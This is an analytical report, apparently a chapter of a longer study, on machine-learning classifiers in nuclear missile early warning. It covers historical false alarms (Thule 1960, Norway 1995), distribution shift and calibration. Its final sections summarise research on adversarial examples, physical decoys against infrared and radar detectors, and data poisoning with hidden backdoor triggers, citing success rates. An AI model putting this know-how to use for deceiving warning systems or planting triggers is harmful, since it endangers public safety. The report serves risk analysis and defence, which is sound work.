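The current system is called EKS or Kupol, and its satellites in elliptical orbits are called Tundra, as Hendrickx explains in *EKS*. Russia had planned to deploy it by 2005 but launched the first satellite on 17 November 2015, according to RussianSpaceWeb. The full system is supposed to have ten satellites, and Russia had launched six by the start of 2026.

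Analysts believe that the Tundra satellites can detect missiles while looking down at the Earth. This lets them cover submarine launch areas as well as the American missile fields. But a sensor that looks down at sunlit clouds lacks a dark background, so it relies more on software to reject reflections. Russia has published no error rates for that software.

### Russian satellite coverage in 2025 and 2026

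Outside estimates of how many Tundra satellites still work have changed several times. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Space segment of Russia's early-warning system* (2025) counted three in March 2025. In December, *The space segment of the Russian early-warning system* (2025), also from the project, suggested that only one might be left. The project's later summary, *Early warning*, lists four that may have been operational in January 2026.

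The estimates vary because they are based on orbital data. A working satellite regularly corrects its orbit, so analysts infer that it has failed when they see no correction at the expected time. But a late correction can make a working satellite appear to have failed, and a satellite could keep manoeuvring after its sensor had stopped working. For example, the March 2025 count treated Cosmos-2546 as finished, but the January 2026 list includes it.

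Four satellites are the minimum working configuration, according to NV's *Russia loses most of its missile-warning satellite group* (2025). They are thought to be enough for continuous coverage of possible launch areas, but they don't guarantee two views of the same launch. When Oko was down to four satellites around 2000, no more than one could observe the American missile fields at any time.

Experts disagree about how dangerous the gaps are. Postol (2022) argues that severe shortfalls in Russia's satellites and the growing power of American nuclear forces have pushed Russia into a posture in which its forces would launch automatically under certain conditions. Podvig sees less danger, because Russia relies less on satellites than the United States does and its commanders have long known the satellites' limits.

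Podvig's view fits the Soviet record better, but Russian policy may have changed. Since 2020 Russia's published doctrine has allowed nuclear use after "reliable data" of a ballistic missile launch against Russia. Podvig thinks this provision may be meant partly to keep an attacker uncertain, and that the basic procedures are probably the same. If Russian leaders did intend to act on such data, losing satellites would leave them more dependent on radar, with no infrared sensor to check whether an object on the radar had come from an American missile field.

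## A research rocket taken for a missile: Norway in 1995

On 25 January 1995, a Russian early-warning radar detected a research rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched from the island of Andøya, off Norway's north-west coast. The radar's computers probably identified it as a Trident, an American submarine-launched nuclear missile. Unlike the Soviet satellite in 1983, the radar had detected a real rocket, so a missile classifier would have confirmed the alarm. The mistake was about the rocket's purpose, and correcting it took other information, such as where the rocket was heading, whether anyone had announced the launch and what else was in the air.

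### Why it looked like a Trident

The rocket was a four-stage Black Brant XII carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Its last stage burned out 93 seconds after launch, according to RealClearHistory's *An Almost Nuclear War By Accident* (2018). NASA's *Sounding of the Cleft Ion Fountain Energization Region (SCIFER)* records that the rocket then coasted north over Svalbard and reached an altitude of nearly 1,500 km. Smithsonian magazine reports that it fell into the sea 24 minutes after launch.

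The radar stood near Olenegorsk on the Kola peninsula, about 700 km from Andøya, and the curve of the Earth hid anything below an altitude of roughly 40 km. Forden and colleagues explain why the visible part of the flight resembled that of a Trident missile. The first two stages fell away too low for the radar to detect. The third also burned out below the horizon, but its momentum carried it into view, where it trailed the rocket much as a Trident's discarded first stage would. The fourth stage had about the speed and altitude of a Trident's second stage. The rocket also ejected its nose cone at about the time a Trident would.

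A classifier trained to identify types of missile might well have made the same mistake, because it would have relied on the same signs. Andøya had launched more than 600 rockets by then, but Podvig notes that the 1995 rocket was significantly larger than any before it.

### A notice that went astray

Norway had announced the launch. On 21 December 1994 its foreign ministry told the embassies in Oslo by letter that a four-stage Black Brant XII and two small weather rockets would fly between 15 January and 10 February, sometime between 5 a.m. and noon. The letter also gave the areas where each stage would fall. General Eugene Habiger, a former head of US Strategic Command, says in Frontline's *how close did we come?* that Norway also sent the usual warning to aviators.

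Neither message reached the Russian command centre. In The Moscow Times' *Ministry Warned, Twice*, a Russian foreign ministry official insists that the Defence Ministry received the notice on 28 December and again on 30 December. The Defence Ministry would not comment. Podvig thinks the radar operators, and perhaps the early-warning command centre, never received the notice. Or someone may have filed it as one more research launch without noticing the size of the rocket.

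### How far the alarm went

On 26 January Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, said he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, to consult his defence minister and generals while they tracked the rocket. The briefcase is a terminal for communicating with the military leadership and authorising the preliminary command, which is not itself a launch order.

Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) compares Western and Russian accounts of the incident, which differ greatly. Peter Vincent Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. The US military's European Command (EUCOM) writes in its history that Russia "almost launches a nuclear attack".

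People closer to the Russian system describe a less serious incident. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian diplomat, wrote that the alert went automatically up to Yeltsin's briefcase but ended within minutes, reportedly without reaching the crews at missile bases. According to Habiger, the duty general followed a checklist that required him to contact the President, and officers judged the rocket harmless within tens of seconds, before any nuclear force changed its status. General Vladimir Dvorkin, who directed a research institute of the Russian Defence Ministry, told Frontline that no president would launch on information about one missile, or even two or three.

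Podvig doubts that Yeltsin used the briefcase that day. No knowledgeable source without a stake in the story has confirmed that he did, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated the terminal to him a day later. The newspaper Kommersant suggested at the time that the briefcase was a useful reminder of Russia's military power after the war in Chechnya had damaged the country's image. Izvestia later reported that the warning forces, facing a reorganisation, wanted to show Yeltsin their importance. Podvig told Russia Matters that he would rate the danger at 3 out of 10.

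Most of these witnesses had an interest in the story. Yeltsin had reason to dramatise it, Dvorkin to reassure Americans, and Habiger was passing on an explanation he found credible. The evidence is fairly good that the radar raised an alarm and that news of the launch reached a command centre in Moscow, but weak that Yeltsin considered a nuclear strike. If Podvig is right about the briefcase, Barrett and colleagues overstated the level of the alarm when they compared it to a Missile Attack Conference, which would bring in the President.

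Bruce Blair made a more careful case for concern. He told Frontline that there was some risk of a mistaken launch, though he couldn't say how much, and that the same alarm could have been far more dangerous in a different context. His second point holds whether or not anyone opened the briefcase in 1995.

### When a single missile could be an attack

Military planners had a scenario in which an attack began with a single missile, although Petrov had reasoned in 1983 that nobody starts a war with five. A Trident would explode its warheads high above the Arctic, blinding Russia's radars while the main attack approached. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995* describes this as the kind of attack both militaries worried about throughout the Cold War.

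The rocket's path fitted this scenario because it crossed the route from the main American missile fields to Moscow. According to one Russian newspaper account, the military concluded that a missile heading away from Russia could not blind the radars. Forden and his co-authors argue more convincingly that it could, because the explosions only have to take place between the radar and the incoming missiles.

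How much the small number of missiles lowers the odds of an attack therefore depends on how an attack would begin. If one attack in ten would begin with a single missile, and research rockets nearly always fly alone, then detecting a single missile has a likelihood ratio of about 0.1 and cuts the odds of an attack to about a tenth. If every attack would begin with a single missile, the ratio would be about 1 and the odds would barely change.

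But if the scenario were true, other events should soon follow, and staff can check for them. Russian radars would detect an ICBM about 15 minutes after its launch. Suppose satellites have detected no launches five minutes into the rocket's flight. If detection takes a minute, any ICBMs must have launched after minute four, and the radar could not detect them until about minute 19. An explosion at minute five would therefore hide nothing unless it blinded the radar for more than 14 minutes.

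According to Forden and colleagues, Russia's satellites were watching the American missile fields that morning, so its leaders could be confident that no ICBM attack was under way. They couldn't rule out an attack with submarine-launched Tridents, because the satellites didn't reliably cover the Atlantic and Pacific. If half of all attacks of this kind used only submarine missiles, and the satellites detected 95 per cent of the rest, the lack of a detection would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.53, which would only roughly halve the odds of an attack. If nine in ten such attacks included ICBMs, the ratio would be about 0.15.

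### Predicting where the rocket would land

Once a rocket's engines stop, gravity determines nearly all of its path. Software can fit a path to the radar's measurements and calculate the impact point, and the error shrinks as the radar tracks the rocket for longer. The main source of error is the estimate of the rocket's horizontal speed. If that estimate is wrong by 100 metres per second and the rocket has 1,000 seconds left to fly, the predicted impact point will be wrong by 100 km.

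For a straight-line fit, the error in speed is

σᵥ = σ / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²,

where σ is the typical error of one position measurement, tᵢ is the time of each measurement and t̄ is their average time. More measurements help, and so does spreading them over a longer period. The table assumes that the radar first detected the rocket after 90 seconds and then measured its position every ten seconds, with a typical error of 5 km. These are invented values for a low-resolution radar. The altitudes are a rough calculation from the rocket's peak height and flight time.

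| Time after launch | Altitude | Measurements | Error in speed | Error in impact point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 300 km | 4 | 220 m/s | 300 km |
| 5 minutes | 900 km | 22 | 17 m/s | 20 km |
| 8 minutes | 1,300 km | 40 | 7 m/s | 7 km |

Norway expected the last stage to land in the Arctic Ocean, about 1,500 km from the nearest point of the Russian mainland. An error of 300 km would be small enough to rule out a strike on the mainland after only two minutes, but only if the engines had stopped for good. Software that classified the rocket as a Trident in its second stage would have predicted that a third stage would fire, and four rough measurements could not have shown whether an engine was still burning. A stage that added 2 km per second could have moved the impact point by about 2,600 km, far enough to reach the mainland.

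At two minutes, a well-calibrated prediction would have included that possibility, and the predicted impact area would have covered a large part of northern Russia. By five minutes, the track would have shown that the rocket had been coasting for more than three minutes, and the predicted area would have shrunk to a small patch of the Arctic Ocean.

### What each method offered, minute by minute

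The next table compares path prediction with the other three checks. The last row assumes that an attacker's explosion was equally likely at any moment between minute 2 and minute 12, when the rocket was near its highest point.

| Method | Two minutes | Five minutes | Eight minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching against launch notices | Date, hour and rough launch area match | Direction and impact area match too | Little new |
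| Path prediction | Rocket could still reach Russia | Rocket will land in the Arctic Ocean | Same, with a smaller error |
| Satellites | No ICBM launches so far | An explosion now could hide ICBMs only if the radar stayed blind for 14 minutes | ICBM attack less likely still, submarine attack possible |
| Model of a blinding attack | One missile fits the model | No explosion yet, ratio of 0.7 | No explosion yet, ratio of 0.4 |

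Checking the launch against advance launch notices would have given the most useful evidence soonest, and it requires no machine learning. Suppose that 95 per cent of announced launches match their notices and that one attack in 1,000 would match by coincidence. A match then divides the odds of attack by 950. But an attacker might read the notice and fire at the announced time. If one attacker in 20 would do that, a match divides the odds by only about 19.

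The Norwegian notice was also rather vague. It covered seven hours a day for 27 days, a total of 189 hours, and gave no speed or peak altitude. But it listed only one Black Brant, so software should have crossed that rocket off after the launch and treated a second one as unannounced. Matching launches to the notice would not have helped if the notice never reached the computer, and it probably didn't reach the people at the radar.

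The evidence is better at eight minutes than at five, but waiting for it leaves less time to respond. Forden and colleagues estimate that Tridents fired from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow less than ten minutes after the radar first detected them. If the radar had first detected them when it detected the research rocket, Moscow could have been destroyed by around minute 11. A leader who waited for the evidence at eight minutes would have had about three minutes left.

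Russian leaders reportedly tracked the rocket for roughly ten minutes before ending the alert. The paper suggests they took this long because they had so little information about Tridents. With better software, they could have learned sooner where the rocket would land, but software could not have replaced satellites over the oceans.

### Launch notification

After 1995 Norway updated its procedures for announcing launches. In January 1999 it launched another research rocket, after giving notice as it had in 1995. The Russian missile forces announced that their sensors had detected the rocket and that its path posed no threat, according to the Jamestown Foundation. This is one case, but it suggests that operators using the same radars could treat such a launch as routine when the notice arrived.

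In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching an ICBM or a submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. The agreement did not cover research rockets or other countries' launches, so it did not apply to the Black Brant. Sokov's *Could Norway Trigger a Nuclear War?*, published by PONARS Eurasia, proposed separate rules for certain civilian launches to close this gap.

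Two agreements in 2000 went further. In June, Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to open a joint data exchange centre in Moscow, where officers from both countries would share data from their warning systems. A memorandum in December would have extended launch notices to most ballistic missiles and space rockets, with the centre handling the messages. The centre never opened, because the two governments disagreed about taxes and liability and their relations later worsened. The wider notification system never began operating either.

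A temporary version of the centre had operated over the New Year's weekend of 2000, when both countries feared computer failures. Forden and his co-authors report that Russians still suspected the United States of wanting a permanent centre to study their weaknesses. A cheaper proposal was to send filtered American satellite data to Moscow by a dedicated line, for about $5 million over five years. Forden and his co-authors object that a country planning a surprise attack would hardly send accurate data about it. If Russian leaders expected the data to show no launches whether or not the United States had attacked, its likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

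Under the Hague Code of Conduct, adopted in 2002, members are expected to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets. More than 140 countries have joined, including Russia, the United States and Norway, but China has not. The code isn't legally binding and doesn't mention research rockets by name.

The 1988 agreement has outlasted most other arms control agreements between the United States and Russia. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' strategic weapons, in February 2023, but said it would keep giving notice of launches. New START expired in February 2026, but the 1988 agreement is separate and did not expire with it.

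Russian radars will probably detect more large rockets from Andøya. The site hosted its first successful orbital launch in September 2026, and the Hague Code does cover orbital launches.

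## Conditions the classifier has never seen

The 1983 alarm began with an unusual alignment of sun and cloud, and the 1995 alarm with a research rocket larger than any that Andøya had launched before. Both were new to the warning system, and trained classifiers are least dependable in such cases. Developers measure a classifier's error rates on past data, and those rates hold only while new data resembles the old. A change in the data that breaks this resemblance is called distribution shift.

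| What changes | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The missile | A new type whose engines burn for half as long | Classifier rejects a real launch |
| The sensor | A more sensitive satellite, or an ageing detector | Errors of both kinds |
| Weather and sunlight | The reflections of 1983 | False positives |
| The background | Fires, interceptors and explosions during a war | False positives, and real tracks lost in the clutter |
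| The share of real missiles | Hundreds of launches in a day instead of a few | Scores no longer match the true probability |

Two recent studies of software that finds small, faint targets in infrared images suggest how far performance can fall. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Generalizable Infrared Small Target Detection*, trained and tested detectors on images from the same collection. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection*, tested detectors on that collection but trained them on another. The four detectors that appear in both studies missed 5 to 6 per cent of targets after training on the same collection, and 16 to 20 per cent after training on the other one. For two of them, the number of pixels wrongly marked as targets also tripled.

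The two groups worked separately, so the comparison is rough, and the targets weren't missile plumes. But two collections of ordinary infrared images probably differ much less than peacetime and a nuclear war do.

### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960 a new American radar at Thule in Greenland reported a missile attack when the moon rose. The radar had begun initial operations four days earlier. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official history of the radar network, the moon triggered alarm level five, then the highest, at NORAD.

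A radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return. An object at the edge of Thule's range, about 4,600 km away, would return an echo in 0.03 seconds. An echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds, and by then the radar had sent many more pulses. A computer that matched the echo to a recent pulse would have calculated a distance of at most a few thousand kilometres, which is plausible for a missile.

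There were signs that the object wasn't a missile. The radar swept two beams, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon, and Ray writes that the moon reached the upper beam 20 minutes after the lower one. A missile would probably have taken a minute or two, because the beams are only about 180 km apart at a distance of 3,000 km. The computers also predicted no impact points, so NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. But Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes a "frantic flap", with bombers poised on the runways. It is hard to know how worried people were, because official historians have reason to emphasize calm and magazine journalists have reason to emphasize drama.

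The Air Force's requirement of November 1957 called for a system that would reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric phenomena. Ray's summary of the requirement doesn't mention the moon, and Wright (2015) says in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that nobody had considered the problem during the design. If developers had assembled training data to meet that requirement, they would have included meteors and aurora but probably no moonrise.

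Engineers soon kept the moon's echoes out of the computer by making the radar change frequency faster than a pulse could travel to the moon and back, according to Scripps News. The next false alarms came from vehicles near the antennas and from test equipment, and later ones from satellites and their fragments. Engineers fixed each problem, but no fix prevented the next one. Twenty years later, according to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), Harold Brown was still warning President Carter that "another, unrelated malfunction" might someday cause a false alert.

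### Training on simulated attacks

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) says there is "zero actual data" on what would reliably indicate an imminent pre-emptive nuclear attack, referring to signs that intelligence services look for, such as military preparations. Sensor data is less scarce, because test launches produce real plumes and radar tracks. But nobody has recorded hundreds of missiles rising together, or warheads exploding within view of the satellites and perhaps blinding them. Developers have to simulate those conditions, for instance by copying recorded plumes into a single scene, varying the launch times and adding sensor noise.

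A classifier trained on careful simulations can still perform badly on real images. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, trained neural networks on 806 simulated radar images of ten types of military vehicle and tested them on real ones. Although the simulated images matched the real ones in viewing angle and vehicle configuration, the networks classified only 11 to 26 per cent of the real images correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. After the researchers added heavy random noise to the training images, accuracy rose to as much as 92 per cent.

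The noise probably stopped the networks from relying on details that existed only in the simulation, but the researchers chose the amount of noise by testing on real images. Developers of a warning classifier could do the same for single missiles, but they have no real attack to test on.

Simulations also depend on their designers' beliefs about how an attack would begin. If every simulated attack were massive, a classifier would learn to give a single missile a low score, even though Russian planners in 1995 feared an attack that opened with one. The Soviet Union had a related problem with VRYAN, a KGB computer program meant to show when a pre-emptive strike was necessary. Horowitz and colleagues write that intelligence officers tended to submit data that fitted their leaders' fears, and that the program's assessments then reinforced those fears.

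### When a score of 99 per cent is wrong

A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Of the tracks it scores at 99 per cent, about 99 in 100 should be missiles. Developers check this by grouping test tracks by score and counting the missiles in each group, so the result applies only to data like the test data.

A change in the share of real missiles among tracks is enough to spoil calibration. Suppose half the training tracks are missiles and the classifier is well calibrated on them, so a score of 99 per cent means odds of 99 to 1. If the deployed classifier receives only one missile track for every 1,200 false ones, Bayes' rule gives odds of 99 to 1,200 for the same score, or a probability of about 8 per cent. Developers can correct for this if they know the true share, but it could change greatly within hours at the start of a war.

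Classifiers can also give extreme scores to inputs unlike anything in their training data. Suppose a classifier uses logistic regression with brightness as its only feature. False tracks in the archive have a brightness of about 2 and missiles about 6, and training produces z = 2(x − 4), where x is the brightness. A typical missile has a z of 4 and a score of 98 per cent. A source with a brightness of 12, twice that of a typical missile, has a z of 16 and a score of 99.99999 per cent.

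The archive contains nothing as bright as this source, so the score is an extrapolation, and the source could be a sunlit cloud. Neural networks usually calculate their final scores in a similar way, so their scores can approach certainty in a region where they have no examples.

Wright reports that the Thule radar gave its warning with 99.9 per cent certainty. Ray's history mentions only the alarm level, so it isn't clear what the percentage measured or whether the computers produced it. If they did, nobody could have checked it against experience, because the radar had been operating for only four days. Confirming that such warnings are right 999 times in 1,000 would take thousands of warnings.

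### Software that flags unfamiliar inputs

One possible safeguard is a second program that detects inputs unlike the training data. Rainey and colleagues tested a version that uses the numbers a neural network calculates from an image just before it chooses a category. The program measures the distance between a new image's numbers and those of the most similar training image. If that distance is greater than it is for 99 per cent of the training images, the program flags the new image as unfamiliar.

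The table gives the results for four of the networks trained with added noise.

| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, from a similar angle | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, from a steeper angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of objects, and random noise | 100% | No correct answer exists |

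The program flagged everything that was completely unrelated to the task. But it also flagged most of the noise-free simulated images, which the networks classified well, and passed most of the real images, which they classified less well. The networks misclassified 8 to 24 per cent of the real images from a similar angle that the program passed. The network with the most flags on the steeper images was also the most accurate on them, though there were only 114. Rainey and her co-authors conclude that their method is a poor guide to whether a classifier will be right.

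Part of the problem is that the program relies on the network's own numbers. Training keeps the information that separates the categories and tends to discard the rest. If an unfamiliar input differs from the archive only in something the network has discarded, the program can't detect the difference.

Even with better software, a flag for data unlike the classifier's training data could, like a sudden jump in the number of reported missiles, be about as likely in a real attack as in a strange false alarm. The flag is a reason to disregard the classifier's score, but not to dismiss the warning.

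### Three million trials

Warning software has to be extremely accurate because it processes so many events. At the Space Force's figure of 6,500 potential missile events a month, a false-positive rate of one in a million would produce one false positive about every 13 years.

Proving such a low rate takes an enormous number of tests. The formula used earlier for missed launches also gives the highest error rate p that is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with n independent trials without an error:

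(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Showing that the error rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without an error. The table applies the rule to the counts of events given earlier.

| Type of event | Number a year | Upper limit on error rate after ten perfect years | Years needed to show one in a million |
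|---|---|---|---|
| Potential missile events | 78,000 | 1 in 260,000 | 38 |
| Missile launches | 1,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 3,000 |
| Possible threats to North America, 1979–80 | 98 | 1 in 330 | 31,000 |
| Threat Assessment Conferences, 1979–80 | 2.7 | 1 in 9 | 1.1 million |

Satellites record glints, fires and test launches every day, so archived tracks are plentiful. Alarms that look like an attack are rare, but they are the ones that could mislead a commander. A classifier could be right about 78,000 mostly easy tracks a year, fail on the two or three events that bring senior officers into a conference, and still have an overall error rate close to zero.

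Even the first row is optimistic, because it assumes that the trials are independent. A hundred glints from the same bank of cloud are closer to one trial than to a hundred. If every hundred events counted as one trial, ten years without an error would show only that the error rate was below about 1 in 2,600. The trials also have to be representative, and peacetime tracks cannot represent wartime conditions, however many are collected.

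If the classifier makes one error, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n. Developers will want to retrain the classifier to correct the error. But retraining produces a new classifier, which they need to test on fresh data because the old test influenced its training.

### Do rules and people cope better?

Supporters of machine learning can reply, with good evidence, that older software and people also fail in new conditions. The Thule alarm involved no machine learning. Horowitz and colleagues say that software built on fixed rules often performs poorly in novel situations, and that analysts who write rules for detecting a coming attack may not know what the signs would be. They also describe how a software fault disabled navigation and other systems on eight F-22 fighters in 2007 when they crossed the international date line. The crossing was a new condition for the software, although engineers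 knew about the date line.

Fu and colleagues tested older hand-built filters alongside neural networks trained on a different collection of images. On one collection, the filter that found the most targets found 81 per cent and wrongly marked about 625 pixels per million, while one of the networks found 83 per cent and wrongly marked 53. On another, a filter found 78 per cent and a network 77 per cent, but the filter wrongly marked eight times as many pixels.

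The networks therefore kept an advantage outside their training data, although they performed worse there than on familiar images. This is also evidence against the political scientist Nathan Orlando's argument, in an article summarised by RTVI, that the slightest departure from standard procedure can paralyse or deceive an AI system.

Retraining is a weaker answer. It can deal with a cause of false alarms that someone has already identified, as the engineers at Thule did with the moon, but it can also make other errors more common. When Lu and colleagues trained five detectors on a mixture of image collections instead of one, four of them produced more false detections on the original collection. One went from 62 wrongly marked pixels per million to about 7,000. The best detector improved slightly, so retraining doesn't always do harm, but developers need to repeat all their tests after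 adding new examples.

Testing against simulated cases has a similar limit, because it can show how a classifier handles meteors, new missiles or a damaged sensor only if someone thinks to include them. Test cases written from the 1957 requirement would not have included the moon.

People can use knowledge that isn't in the sensor data, such as Petrov's beliefs about how the United States would attack. But they can also misjudge an unfamiliar situation, and they have only minutes to assess it. Evidence that the alternatives to a classifier also fail is a convincing argument against keeping old filters just because they are old. It is a reason to combine methods that fail in different ways, not to act on a classifier's score alone.

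### Limiting the harm

A classifier can abstain, or decline to classify an input, when the input is unfamiliar. In Rainey's experiment, the most accurate of the four networks would have abstained on 32 per cent of the real images taken from a similar angle. This would have reduced its error rate from 13 per cent to 8 per cent, a modest gain for leaving so many images unclassified.

The software should then show the track and the measurements to an operator, without hiding the track or declaring an attack. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that the Soviet display in 1983 would have been less misleading if it had reported a "flash", which the sensor had measured, instead of a "launch".

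Abstaining adds to the operators' workload. If the software abstained on 1 per cent of 6,500 events a month, operators would have to examine about two extra events a day. If a war raised the share to 30 per cent, they would have to examine 65 a day even with no increase in events, so the classifier would save them the least work when they were busiest.

Developers can also run a new classifier in shadow mode, in which it processes live data alongside the existing system but has no effect on warnings. Engineers investigate the cases where the two disagree or the new software is wrong. At Thule, a month of this would have covered a full lunar cycle and very probably exposed the problem with the moon. Rare conditions require much longer trials. If a certain kind of reflection occurs at random once every five years on average, a one-year trial has only an 18 per cent chance of including it.

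A simple check that doesn't depend on training data protects against causes of false alarms that nobody has listed. For example, software could test whether a radar object crosses both beams within a few minutes and has a predicted impact point. The moon failed both tests, and a designer could write them without having anticipated false alarms from the moon.

Such a check could also make low error rates easier to prove. Suppose the classifier wrongly reports one harmless event in 10,000, and the check wrongly passes one in 100. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on one harmless event in a million. Showing the two rates separately takes about 30,000 error-free trials for the classifier and 300 for the check, while showing the combined rate directly takes about three million. But showing from data alone that the errors are independent would take roughly as many trials as testing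 the combination directly, so engineers would have to argue from physics that they are independent, as they do for infrared and radar.

The check could also be wrong about a real missile, for instance if a damaged radar could not calculate an impact point. When the check and the classifier disagree, the software should therefore show operators both results instead of cancelling the warning.

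## Deliberate deception of the sensors and the software

The moonrise of 1960 and the clouds of 1983 triggered false alarms by accident, but an adversary could search for the inputs that the software handles worst and produce them. An error rate measured on ordinary events would then be a poor guide to how often the software would fail, because the adversary would choose events likely to cause errors.

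### Three motives

| Who | Aim | What the deception must do |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker | Have a launch missed or reported late | Hide real missiles at a set time, with no chance to rehearse |
| An attacker or rival | Exhaust trust in the system | Cause repeated false alarms without provoking a launch |
| A third party | Make two other states fight | Create a false attack, apparently by the right country, that survives every check until leaders decide |

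Hiding a large attack is difficult. If a trick had a 90 per cent chance of hiding each of 100 missiles, independently of the others, it would hide all of them about three times in 100,000. A flaw that affected the detection of every missile of one type would give the attacker much better odds. Delaying the warning might also be enough. By Marsh's estimates, the President would have at most three minutes to decide how to respond to missiles from a nearby submarine, so a three-minute delay would rule out launch on warning. But American submarines at sea could still retaliate, which limits what the attacker would gain.

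An adversary can exhaust trust in a warning system by causing false alarms, even if each is soon recognised as false. In the earlier example, a satellite wrongly reported an attack in 1 per cent of harmless alerts, and its report raised the probability of attack from 0.1 to 9 per cent. If an adversary pushed that error rate to 20 per cent, the same report would raise the probability only to about 0.5 per cent. The adversary would risk provoking a real launch with one of the false alarms.

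A third party has to fake an attack and hide its own role. Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* suggests that it could, in theory, do this through cyber attacks on early-warning satellites and radars. Its best chance would come during a crisis, when leaders already consider an attack fairly likely.

### Decoys and false signals

The most direct method is to give the sensor something to detect, without tampering with the software. To fake a launch, an adversary would need to show an infrared satellite a source that is as bright as a rocket engine and climbs for several minutes. An actual rocket would probably be the cheapest option. Hiding a real plume is even harder. Blinding the satellite may be easier, but operators would notice, and commanders might treat the outage as a sign of attack.

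Radars are easier to deceive. A transmitter can send back false echoes, and in space a light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead. Decoys can make an attack look larger or confuse missile defences, but a rocket still has to launch them.

Cars offer some experimental evidence, because many combine a camera with radar. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) altered recorded data from one sensor at a time, without access to the internals of the software that combines them. Adding 50 per cent more radar points, all false, lowered the accuracy scores of two object detectors by 2 and 7 per cent. Strong motion blur in the camera images lowered both scores by about 25 per cent. These results can't be applied directly to missile warning, but they suggest that the effect of a false signal depends on how much weight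 the software gives the sensor it comes from.

### Small changes that flip a verdict

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Logistic regression shows why small changes can be enough. Suppose a track classifier uses 50 features, each with a weight of 0.5 or −0.5, and gives a real missile a z of 3, or a score of 95 per cent. Random changes of 0.2 in every feature mostly cancel out and typically move z by about 0.7. If an adversary knows the weights and makes every change in the harmful direction, z falls by 50 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 5, to −2, and the score drops to 12 per cent.

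*SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) shows the same gap between random and chosen changes. It simulates placing four metal reflectors on and around military vehicles to fool classifiers of satellite radar images. With full access to the classifier, optimised placement changed the classification in 69.1 per cent of views, compared with 7.4 per cent for random placement. Knowing the viewing angle as well raised the success rate to 99.2 per cent. Reflectors optimised against one classifier sometimes worked well against another, in one case 76.9 per cent of the time, but many transfers were less successful. According to the paper, nobody has physically demonstrated an attack of this kind on these radars.

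*Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (Yong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a physical test of an attack on an infrared detector. The researchers cut heat-blocking material into a shape they had optimised against the detector, to which they had full access. A person then carried the shape towards a thermal camera. The table shows how often the detector's score for that person stayed below the threshold for reporting someone.

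| Distance | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–45 metres | 100% | 92% | 10% |
| 25–35 metres | 88% | 60% | 11% |
| 15–25 metres | 31% | 16% | 4% |

A low threshold defeated most of the attempts to hide, but it would also produce more false positives. An adversary who caused enough false alarms might persuade a warning system's managers to raise the threshold, which would make a later launch easier to hide.

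An attack on a military warning classifier would be harder than these experiments, partly because the adversary probably wouldn't have the classifier and would have to practise on a substitute. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024) studies an attacker who has only simulated radar images. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026) designs disturbances on a substitute and keeps them small enough to disappear in a radar's normal noise. An attack would also have to work within physical limits. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) criticise earlier attacks on radar-image detectors for neglecting them.

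The need to reach its target largely determines a missile's speed, altitude and brightness, so an attacker can't adjust 50 features freely. The attacker also can't see the classifier's scores, whereas researchers can use them to try thousands of variations and keep the best. Nobody seems to have published an attack on a missile-warning classifier, so the figures of 69 and 100 per cent can't be taken as estimates of the risk. Part of the protection comes from secrecy and would disappear if someone stole the model.

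### Corrupted training data

An adversary could also interfere before the classifier enters service by corrupting its training examples, which is called data poisoning. Crude poisoning, such as switching many labels, lowers ordinary performance, so developers would probably notice. A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is more dangerous. The adversary adds a distinctive mark to some training examples and gives them a false label, and the classifier learns to give that label whenever the mark appears.

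*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested hidden triggers on two standard collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. The attack worked 97 to 100 per cent of the time when 5 to 20 per cent of the training images contained triggers. With 5 per cent of the digit images poisoned, logistic regression gave the attacker's answer 98.6 per cent of the time but lost no accuracy on clean data, so a normal test would have shown nothing wrong.

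Triggers also work on satellite images. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) describes an experiment in which the trigger was a white patch in the corner of an image of a golf course. It also describes later methods whose triggers are invisible to the eye.

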